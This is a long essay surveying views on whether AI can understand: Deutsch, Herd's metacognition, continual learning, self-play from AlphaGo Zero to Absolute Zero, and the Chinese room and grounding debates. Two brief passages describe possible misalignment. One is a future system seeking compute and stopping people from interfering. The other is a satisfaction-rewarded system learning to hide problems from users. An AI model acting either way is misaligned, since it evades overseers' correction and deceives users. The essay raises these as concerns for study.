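The physicist David Deutsch also describes understanding as an activity, though he draws on the philosophy of science. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he follows Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. Observations help eliminate bad guesses, but nobody can derive an explanation from observations alone.

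For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. You could replace the characters and events with others and still predict winter. The modern explanation uses the tilt of the Earth's axis, and you can't easily change one detail of it without spoiling the rest. It also implies that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons.

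Deutsch thinks people can in principle understand anything that anyone could understand. He argues that if an explanation were too much for us, the obstacle would be speed or memory, and we can extend both with writing and computers. He regards belief in any other barrier as no better than belief in the supernatural, because it would put part of nature permanently beyond explanation. He concludes that there is no halfway stage between minds that can create explanations without limit and minds that cannot.

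In Herd's more gradual version, a hunter and a biologist can both understand the platypus well enough for their own purposes. Herd thought that language models already had the parts needed for understanding, whereas Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that building a mind capable of it would take a philosophical breakthrough, because nobody could say how people create explanations.

Deutsch's argument about speed and memory shows at most that a mind with enough of both could hold any explanation, but the mind would still have to find it. Any laptop can in principle run any program, including one that creates explanations if such a program exists, but this doesn't help it write that program.

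His all-or-nothing claim is also hard to test. Suppose a system produces excellent new explanations in mathematics, where it can check proofs, and poor ones in history. It might have the unlimited ability but be bad at criticising historical claims, or it might have a narrower ability that covers mathematics. We couldn't determine which from more successes in mathematics.

### The term, and Herd's revision

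One commenter on Herd's essay rejected both the new term and the talk of AI agency. The commenter thought it inaccurate to say that AI can now design cities, and more accurate to say that city planners can use a machine learning system to analyse survey data about which street designs are safest. In the commenter's view, this wording gives people credit for their work and would reduce the fear of robots taking over.

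Herd replied that he was concerned with future systems. A system that answers a question about how to improve a city differs from one that has the goal of improving it. The second might seek as much computing power as possible and try to stop people from interfering.

The commenter is right that loose wording can hide human work, but the proposed wording becomes misleading as systems do more. If a planner types "make this city safer" and returns a week later to a finished plan, it would be strange to say only that she had used a tool to analyse survey data. We would want to know which decisions she made and which the system made. In any case, the objection is about vocabulary, and someone could accept it and still agree with everything Herd says about platypuses.

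In November 2025 Herd wrote that he was not satisfied with the essay and that it was out of date. He had come to think that people learn to test their concepts, through habits acquired over years of practice, rather than doing it automatically.

He develops this idea in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026). Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Answering "what's three plus negative five?" from memory is an ordinary cognitive skill. Thinking "better double-check that" is metacognition, and doing so consistently when it is worthwhile is a metacognitive skill. Other examples are recalling your provisional conclusions before you change the subject and judging how much a conclusion matters before you accept it. With practice, these thoughts become so quick that people stop noticing them.

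On Herd's account, pretraining teaches habits of thinking poorly because text rarely shows them. Nearly every sentence shows the rules of grammar, but far fewer texts show someone's reasoning, and fewer still show how the person decided what to think about next. Herd suspects that missing habits are a large part of why models seem brilliant in some contexts and incompetent in others.

The revision weakens Herd's earlier case for self-awareness. If our most important thinking skills are mostly unconscious, a being can be very good at understanding the world without understanding how it does so. The revision also makes practice more important, because a learner builds habits by trying things, noticing the results and keeping what worked, whereas a developer can write a script in an afternoon. But Herd allows that a model with fast, low-compute thinking might follow explicit strategies where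 a person relies on habit.

### Reasoning models that check themselves

Developers have since trained models to do some of what Herd proposed scripting. Reasoning models often write "wait" partway through a solution and then reconsider a step. Herd suspects the word plays the same role as a brain mechanism that learns to stop actions likely to turn out badly.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reports that a small amount of training can produce this behaviour. Yang and his colleagues trained an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 26.7% to 50%. About half the answers in the training set were wrong, so the model was probably learning a way of reasoning more than a set of correct answers. Yang concludes that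 the model already had the ability from pretraining and that the examples taught it to use that ability. This fits Herd's claim that habits matter, although this model learned its habits from another model.

The researchers then tried a cruder method. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". This raised accuracy, so the model could benefit from reconsidering its answers, but it had not done so on its own.

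Herd found only one study that directly compares people and reasoning models on these skills, by Kargupta and colleagues (2025). They examined transcripts of people thinking aloud and the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more of their time thinking about how to approach the problem than the models did. On loosely structured problems, where a variety of approaches would help, the models narrowed their range of approaches and often rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting the models to use a more suitable approach sometimes improved their performance, but lowered it almost as often.

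The two kinds of transcript aren't quite equivalent, because a person can reconsider silently, while a model usually has to write something down for the decision to affect its later reasoning. This may partly explain why the models' transcripts were longer, but it doesn't easily explain why the models rechecked what they had already confirmed.

Herd also describes a 2025 test, AbstentionBench, in which some questions have no answer or leave out necessary information. Reasoning models were often worse than older models at declining to answer or asking for clarification. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a confident answer. In another study that year, researchers could partly predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct, though the model itself made poor use of this information.

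All these results come from models released by 2025. Herd expects newer models to be somewhat better but guesses that many of the same weaknesses persist. A further question is how far self-checking can go without outside feedback.

### Agents that keep notes

If a model works out what a platypus is like but its weights stay fixed, it loses the result when the conversation ends. Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge during use, and the simplest way to approximate it is to have the model write things down. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through a harness) can keep a file of project instructions or a description of a procedure that worked. When its context is nearly full, it can write a summary and continue from that.

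*Prosaic Continual Learning* expects such notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. In its example of what can go wrong, the author put a note about an apple where two models would see it. Claude ignored the note when it wasn't relevant, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up, even when it was irrelevant. Keeping the fact was easy, but Kimi failed to judge whether it was relevant, and Herd's account requires that kind of judgement.

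Notes work better for separate facts than for connected bodies of knowledge. A physicist from 1850, given a shelf of modern textbooks and an hour to design a transistor, could look up any page, but each page would depend on ideas she hadn't absorbed. Current models have similar difficulty combining many unfamiliar, related ideas in their context. How the harness preserves earlier reasoning also matters, and may account for much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games.

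### Writing new learning into the weights

The alternative is to keep changing the weights. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the model already had.

Yang defines a continually self-improving system by three properties. It adds new knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting. It produces its own training material and, by learning from it, improves beyond what existing human material allows. It also chooses its own learning method. His experiments address these properties separately.

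In the first, he tried to teach a small model, Llama 3 8B, the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Training on the texts themselves left it worse at answering questions about them. Paraphrasing the texts over and over helped only slowly. So Yang and his colleagues used a method called EntiGraph, in which a language model lists the people, places and ideas in a text and then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way. To limit forgetting, the researchers mixed some general text into the training. They then tested the model on four-option questions, with and without software that searched the original texts:

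| Model | Without the texts | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| The same model after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Without looking anything up, the trained model gained about 80% of the improvement that search gave the original model.

Yang explains the gain with a simplified mathematical model. A collection of texts mentions *V* things, and directly states the relation between any given pair with probability *p* = *λ*/*V*. The learner memorises only the relations it reads. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, it doesn't know how A relates to C until someone writes that down. After *t* rounds of writing down such relations, the share of pairs it knows is roughly

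*p* + *C*(1 − Σ *μ*(*k*)(1 − *aₖ*)ᵗ)

Here *aₖ* is the rate at which the writing covers pairs of type *k*, *μ*(*k*) is the proportion of pairs that are of that type, and *C* depends on how many pairs are connected by a chain of stated relations. For large collections, *C* is about (1 − *ρ*)², where *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = *e*^(*λ*(*ρ*−1)).

With 1,000 things and *λ* = 2, the texts state only 0.2% of the relations directly, but *ρ* is about 0.20 and *C* about 0.63, so enough writing could teach the learner around 63% of them. The learner can't learn the rest, because nothing in the texts connects those pairs. The formula closely fits the accuracy Yang measured. It also suggests why thinking a concept over might help a person who receives no new information.

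But GPT-4 reworked the material for the learner. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the learner, the learner's accuracy was lower but rose at a similar rate with more text. So the gain didn't depend on copying a much stronger model's knowledge.

Yang's second method uses no outside teacher to write the training material. It finds pairs of similar documents in the pretraining text and trains a model to write the second from the first. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, perhaps a programming tutorial from a research paper, and the researchers train on the old and new text together. They compared the result with a model that used the same amount of computation to train repeatedly on the original documents, and with one that had 20 times as much distinct text. A model with 3 billion weights got about 43% of the benefit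 of the extra text, and one with 6 billion got about 58%. People still wrote all the original documents and designed the method, but adding the new documents improved the model more than repeating the originals did.

For the third property, language models proposed changes to training procedures, and software ran the experiments and returned the results. Yang likens this to Popper's method of conjecture and test. One of the strongest results, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came largely from tuning existing settings, and that model's results soon stopped improving. When the researchers used the results as rewards to train a model that proposed ideas, its average idea got better but its best idea did not.

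### What continual learning still lacks

These methods learn inefficiently. EntiGraph used about 350 tokens of study material for every token in the original texts, while a person can answer many questions about a short book after reading it once.

They also rely on people to decide what is worth learning. Yang says that his team designed every component of EntiGraph by hand, and the team also chose the books. In ordinary use, a system would have to choose what to learn from many conversations and half-finished tasks, often with no indication of which of its actions were right. Training on all of it could reinforce mistakes as easily as good habits. Cursor, which makes programming software, has updated one of its models from real use as often as every five hours, but people built the process that turns this use into feedback.

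Some forgetting should be acceptable, since human skills also fade without practice. The harder requirement is to keep general abilities intact through thousands of updates, which a single round of training doesn't test.

Researchers disagree about how soon anyone will solve these problems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and that Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier to solve than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2026, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* reported that many people still saw continual learning as a key missing capability.

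In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job. But a company might want a product that can use Excel now, so the spending is weak evidence about what it expects from later models.

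Herd isn't sure that human-level AI needs continual learning. A model with good enough thinking habits and a large enough store of knowledge might work out most of what it needs within each conversation. But it would have to redo that work every time, and could build on its earlier conclusions only as far as its notes preserved them.

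## The view that a system must learn from its own experience instead of human data

Nearly all of the knowledge that Yang's methods added to a model came from documents that people had written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human data will stop AI from going far beyond human ability. David Silver headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found the field. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

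### Why human data might set a ceiling

Part of their case is that useful human text will run out, as Sutskever also expects. Nor does any text contain a theorem that nobody has found yet. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a system reaches new situations as it improves. For example, a chess program that learns to survive the opening starts to gain experience of endgames.

Another part of the view is about where feedback comes from. An expert who rates a model's proposed cake recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out, while someone who bakes and tastes it can report the actual result. Silver and Sutton call feedback from actual results a grounded reward. They say a system trained on experts' predictions can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the best-known example,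 from the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and human raters would probably have marked it down, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game.

Silver also imagines training a language model in a society where everyone believes that the Earth is flat. The model would learn to reproduce this belief, and a larger model trained on the same writing would reproduce it more fluently. A system that could travel and take measurements might discover that the belief is wrong. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against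 the world.

People's writing can contain evidence against their own beliefs. In a society that believed the Earth was flat, sailors might have recorded that departing ships disappear from the bottom up, and travellers that they saw different stars in the south. A model could in principle work out the Earth's shape from those records, but pretraining would discourage it from saying so by penalising it for predicting "round" wherever the author had written "flat". And if nobody had made the decisive observation, reasoning about the text wouldn't replace it. The hard limit on a system trained only on text is therefore what people have observed, which leaves it room to go beyond their beliefs even though training pushes it towards them.

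More observations might not be enough either. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) examines how Einstein arrived at general relativity with very little data to suggest it. Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that Einstein could not have got his starting assumptions by generalising from data or by deduction. He thinks language models cannot make this kind of leap, and he proposes using world models, which are learned simulations of how an environment behaves, to supply the grounding they lack. If he is right about Einstein, a system could collect experience indefinitely and still not think of the right explanation, or what Deutsch would call the conjecture.

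### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that a system can learn without human examples comes from board games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and his colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, began with random weights and learned only by playing against itself.

Its neural network takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs:

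(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *p* gives a probability for each possible move, and *v* estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move in training, the program looked ahead along 1,600 lines of play. Each line started from the current position and kept choosing the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *k* · *p*(*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

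*Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from that position, and *k* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried, so the search explores those before concentrating on the moves with the best results. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages for every move along the line.

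The network then learned from the results of the search. Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The search tries them 400, 1,000 and 200 times, favouring the second move because it leads to better positions than the network predicted. Dividing these counts by their total, 1,600, gives new probabilities, written *π*, of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these.

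At the end of the game the rules give a result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The full loss for each position is

*ℓ* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term equals 0.64. The second term penalises the gap between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. It equals about 1.72 in the example and would fall to 0.90 if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly. The last term keeps the weights, *θ*, from growing too large.

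The method works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network picks without searching. Once the network has learned to pick those moves directly, a search that uses it can find even better ones. The actual result of each game keeps the process from favoring moves that the program overrates.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A similar network trained on human expert moves was better at predicting what human players would do, but within 24 hours the self-taught program was playing better Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred some that people hadn't used. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long forced sequences of captures, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

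A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The closest comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and search but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. Master was rated 4,858 and lost their match 89 games to 11. Human examples were therefore unnecessary, and may have held Master back slightly. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055, so much of the program's strength came from looking ahead.

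AlphaZero applied the method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a thousand chess games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, which suggests that it had learned to judge which positions were worth examining.

AlphaZero produced most of its own knowledge, but people still supplied the tasks, the feedback and the learning method. Its search also used the rules of the game to work out which position would follow each move, contrary to some accounts that say it learned without them.

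### Carrying self-play over to language models

AlphaProof treats formal mathematics as a game that it wins when a proof checker accepts its proof. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by working with the checker. But it still needed someone to supply problems. A Go program can always play a copy of itself, which is exactly as strong as it is, but a language model learning mathematics or coding has no such automatic supply of problems at the right level.

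*Absolute Zero* (2025) has one language model write small problems about computer programs and then try to solve them. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for the input 5 (deduction), find an input that produces 11 (abduction), or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs (induction). Software runs each proposed program and rejects it if it has errors, does something unsafe or gives different outputs on different runs. The same software supplies the correct answers, whereas in a closed loop the model would mark its own work.

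The model earns a reward for correct solutions, and another for setting useful problems. To estimate how hard a problem is, the training procedure has the model attempt it several times. If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for the proposer is

1 − *r*, or 0 if *r* is 0 or 1

If the model attempts a problem eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0 if the model never solves it, 0.75 if the model solves it twice (a 25% success rate), and 0 if the model solves it every time.

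Under this formula, the proposer does best on average with problems that the model solves about one time in four, so it has to set harder ones as the model improves. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, but a problem that hard will often produce no successes and so no reward. If the model's true chance of solving a problem is *s*, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − *s*) − (1 − *s*)⁸. This is 0.29 when *s* is 5%, peaks at about 0.65 when *s* is roughly 26%, and falls to 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%.

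The researchers started from a single trivial program and trained a version of the Qwen model with 7 billion weights that its developers had specialised for code. Its average on coding tests rose by 5 points to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests rose by 15.2 points to 39.1%, even though all its practice problems were about code. Its combined average was slightly higher than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. Larger models had larger combined gains: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

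The word "zero" applies only to this last stage of training. The Qwen models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the gains may partly reflect abilities they learned then, as Yang concluded about his own 26-minute training run. The starting model also mattered, since the same procedure raised a Llama model's combined score by only about 3 points. When the researchers trained the model to solve problems but didn't reward it for setting good ones, the score fell by only 1.4 points. This suggests that learning to set problems contributed less than the steady supply of checked answers.

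The method needs a pretrained model because a language model that started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, would almost never earn a reward. If it picked at random from 100,000 tokens, it would have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing a particular 20-token answer. In Go, two players making random legal moves still finish a game, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from at the start.

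### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver now wants to do without pretraining. In January 2026 Kahn reported that Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. A person familiar with Silver's thinking said the company would try to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company calls this a "superlearner".

The fullest public description comes from an investor. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin say the system will learn without pretraining or imitating people. They say it will start with elementary movement and use the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They hope it will rediscover language, mathematics and science and then go further. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* similarly describes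 algorithms that interact with an environment, test ideas and improve over time.

This goes well beyond what Silver and Sutton proposed together. They cite AlphaProof, which started from human proofs, and suggest that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning. They also say that human interaction can be part of a system's experience, as it is for a dog. A superlearner that had to rediscover language would be attempting something no human child does.

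Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion for the attempt at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round, according to Muvija M's April 2026 report for Reuters. Sequoia, where Huang and Lin work, led the round with Lightspeed, and Nvidia and Google took part. The British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, invested $20 million, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund added an undisclosed amount. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver had recruited four former DeepMind colleagues. Three of them had worked on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II.

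The investors' and the government's announcements report no results from Ineffable itself and rely instead on Silver's record at DeepMind. Huang and Lin overstate what that record shows. They say removing human pretraining and relying on self-play raised AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Master had already reached 4,858 with human pretraining, so most of that rise must have come from other improvements to the program.

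### Worlds without rules or a score

Most real-world problems have neither the exact rules nor the clear winner that AlphaZero relied on. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones where the rewards seem ill-defined. They think such systems can now do so, because work on language models has shown how a system can act across a wide range of tasks and because many measurements of the world could serve as rewards.

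Physicists raised a practical version of the objection with Silver in September 2025, at a panel that Harris (2025) describes in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad explained that the magnets at the Large Hadron Collider must be controlled to keep protons on course, and that a system learning this job by trial and error could melt the beam pipe with a single mistake. Kyle Cranmer added that even harmless experiments take time and money. AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would have taken about 560 years on a single board at an hour a game. Silver replied that people should use the method where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid large ones. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help in fields where small mistakes teach little about large ones.

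Simulated worlds avoid the cost and the danger. A system can also learn things from them that their designers don't know. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, and players are still discovering what follows from them. A simulator built from known physics might let a system find a better engine or a stronger alloy. But if a simulator's designers believed the Earth was flat, its Earth would be flat, and all experience in it would confirm their belief. Huang and Lin hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, it would derive the laws its programmers had put in, and it would still need real measurements to find out whether they were true.

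Sutton has doubts about simulators. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview about the company they founded, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator or any system trying to understand it. They conclude that a system has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it operates. If they are right, a superlearner could start learning in a simulated world but would have to continue in the real one.

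A system could instead learn its own model of the world and plan with that. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, did this for games. It learned to predict the reward, the value of each position and the best next move, and searched ahead using those predictions instead of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and learned dozens of Atari video games. This is good evidence that a system can plan without knowing the rules in advance. But MuZero trained in games that enforced the rules and provided the score, so its success doesn't resolve the objection about missing rewards.

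Learned models can also reduce how much experience a system needs. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, scored above the typical human level across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But planning with a learned model is risky because the search looks for the action the model rates highest, and so tends to find actions the model overrates. The system then has to try its plans for real, which brings back the problem of the beam pipe.

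Dreamer, another system that plans with a learned model, shows how much can depend on the reward. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. A player has to gather wood, make tools and mine better materials before reaching diamonds, and there is no single correct route. The environment rewarded Dreamer for reaching each of twelve milestones along the way, so the rewards contained human knowledge about how to reach a diamond, even though nobody showed the system how to achieve any of the steps.

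For the real world, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements. A health assistant helping someone get fitter could follow their data for months, with a reward that combines resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A system trying to discover stronger materials could use tensile strength. These signals can contradict what people believe, so they answer the flat-Earth argument better than a simulator does. People would still decide which measurements count, and a measurement can improve without the thing they care about improving. For example, some heart drugs lower resting heart rate without making a person fitter.

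Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. Users would report how satisfied they were, and a second network would learn from those reports how to adjust the combination of measurements. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and admit that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that powerful future systems may have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but strongly rejects the idea that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on users being able to notice and correct problems, but a system that earns reward when users are satisfied may learn to keep them from noticing.

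The lack of a score is less of a problem for learning how the world works than for deciding what to do in it. A system that predicts where a thrown ball will land can compare its prediction with where the ball lands, without anyone having to define success. But it still has to choose what to try next. A system rewarded for curiosity, in the sense of seeking out whatever it predicts badly, could earn rewards forever by watching random static, from which it would learn nothing. Rewarding it for reducing its prediction error avoids this, because the error on random static never falls.

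## The view that none of these routes leads to understanding

Some philosophers would deny that a model understood anything even if it had read everything people have written, learned good habits of thought and gathered years of its own experience. They disagree about whether it would lack meaning, feeling, or membership in a community whose members are held responsible for what they say. Whether better training could ever help depends on which of these is missing.

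### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument of this kind, the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. The person finds the matching shapes in the book, follows the instructions and passes back answers so good that the people outside assume they are dealing with a fluent speaker. But the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that syntax (the rules for handling symbols) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). A computer only follows such rules, so in his view no program could produce understanding just by running.

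The systems reply is that the person, the rule book and the notes might together understand Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work in their head. The person would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply object that the same head could contain a second set of beliefs that the person has no access to.

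Both sides rely on intuitions about a scene nobody could witness. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token the same way. We have no experience of anything like this, so our strong sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese is poor evidence, though that doesn't show that something in the room does understand it.

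Later arguments are more specific about what is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. The chain of definitions has to end somewhere outside language, though not every word needs its own link to the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

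In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models. In their example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

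The octopus argument combines a prediction about what such a system can do with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly. GPT-2, an early language model, gave useless answers when Bender and Koller asked it the bear question, but current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. Part of the reason is that the octopus saw only two people's messages, while a model's training text includes survival guides. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, since a system could give good advice without its words referring to any bears. But without the predicted failure, the octopus example gives us less reason to believe the claim.

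Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, instead argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. This fits some cases well, such as wind blowing sand into the shape of the words "turn left", where nobody has told you to turn left. A model's replies are different, because they depend systematically on what you asked. In discussing whether chatbots are speakers, Piwek notes that even Paul Grice, the philosopher who tied meaning to speakers' intentions, didn't want to fill every conversation with complicated psychological events. Piwek sees this as a hint of another approach, based on whether the machine takes part in the social practice of using language.

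Other replies deny that a speaker needs its own contact with the world. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a view on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Few people have perceived justice, a prime number or a quark, and text contains plenty of information about how these concepts relate to others. On another view, we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because we belong to a community with a history of using the name. Models learn from that community's writing, so their words might refer to the same things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies.

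The reply about community seems to me the stronger of the two, because relations between concepts can't by themselves determine what the concepts are about. A perfect map with no place names might fit two different islands equally well. But if somebody has already labelled the map, a newcomer can use the labels without visiting either island. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks the dispute is ultimately empirical and that researchers should settle it by examining models' inner representations. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that slogans such as "stochastic parrots" don't establish a fundamental limit on grounding, but add that this doesn't show what current systems can do.

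Developers have also begun to give models the contact that Harnad asked for. Many models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and agents act on their surroundings. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they point out that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text in its context. It affects the weights only if developers later train on records of the agent's actions. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether acting this way changes how a model represents word meanings.

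Searle had considered a similar objection, the robot reply, in 1980. He said that if engineers put the room inside a robot and connected it to cameras, the person would simply receive more symbols. But the optic nerve delivers only electrical pulses, so this answer seems to rule out understanding in brains as well. Searle responded that brains have biological powers that cause understanding, and that a program doesn't gain those powers by imitating what a brain does. He left it to science to discover what the powers are.

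A change in training could therefore answer some versions of the argument but not others. Bender and Koller's claim is about learning from form alone, so it doesn't cover a system that also learns from images and actions. Harnad thought neural networks might learn to connect names with the things they perceive. Searle accepts that the Chinese room could answer perfectly and denies only that its symbols mean anything to it. No change in training would satisfy him, because the result would still be a program. He could accept an artificial mind only if its hardware had the causal powers of a brain.

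### Sentences that nobody answers for

Robert Brandom locates sapience in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, rather than in something inside the speaker. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) divides his account into layers. The lowest contains things that respond reliably to their surroundings, such as a thermostat that responds to cold or a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red objects. In the next layer, rational beings can also give reasons for what they say and ask others for theirs. Above them, logical beings can also discuss the reasoning itself, using words such as "if" and "not" to state what follows from what. Critics doubt that any being could be rational without also being logical in this sense.

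A child who says "red" differs from the parrot because the child's remark implies that the object is coloured and rules out its being green, and other people will hold the child to both. In Brandom's terms, a speaker who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment* to it and to what follows from it. The speaker also needs an *entitlement* to the claim, which usually comes from having good reasons. Listeners track one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The table shows how this might go when Dana identifies a mushroom for Lee.

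| What happens | How the score changes |
|---|---|
| Dana says the mushroom is a chanterelle | She takes on a commitment to this and to what follows from it, such as that the mushroom is edible |
| Lee asks how she knows | She has to give a reason or lose her entitlement |
| Dana says its gills fork and run down the stem | She takes on a new commitment, which supports the original one |
| Lee points out that it grew in a clump on a dead stump | Chanterelles don't normally grow that way, so she has to explain this or withdraw her claim |

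A chatbot could produce every one of Dana's lines. But if Lee eats the mushroom on Dana's word and becomes ill, he can blame her, and she will have to answer for what she said. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a language model can't be held responsible in this way. Only people decide whether its output is correct and bear responsibility for acting on it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. A better model's output would be more persuasive, but Fenoglio thinks only people would still judge it and bear that responsibility, because standing is a position within a practice and no test of ability can detect it.

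Fenoglio extends the argument to LeCun's proposal for systems that learn how the physical world works. By design, such a system ignores details that don't matter to its task, much as people do. But its designers set the objective that determines what matters, whereas people can argue with one another about what ought to matter. A richer inner model would therefore improve the system's predictions without enabling it to take part in such discussions.

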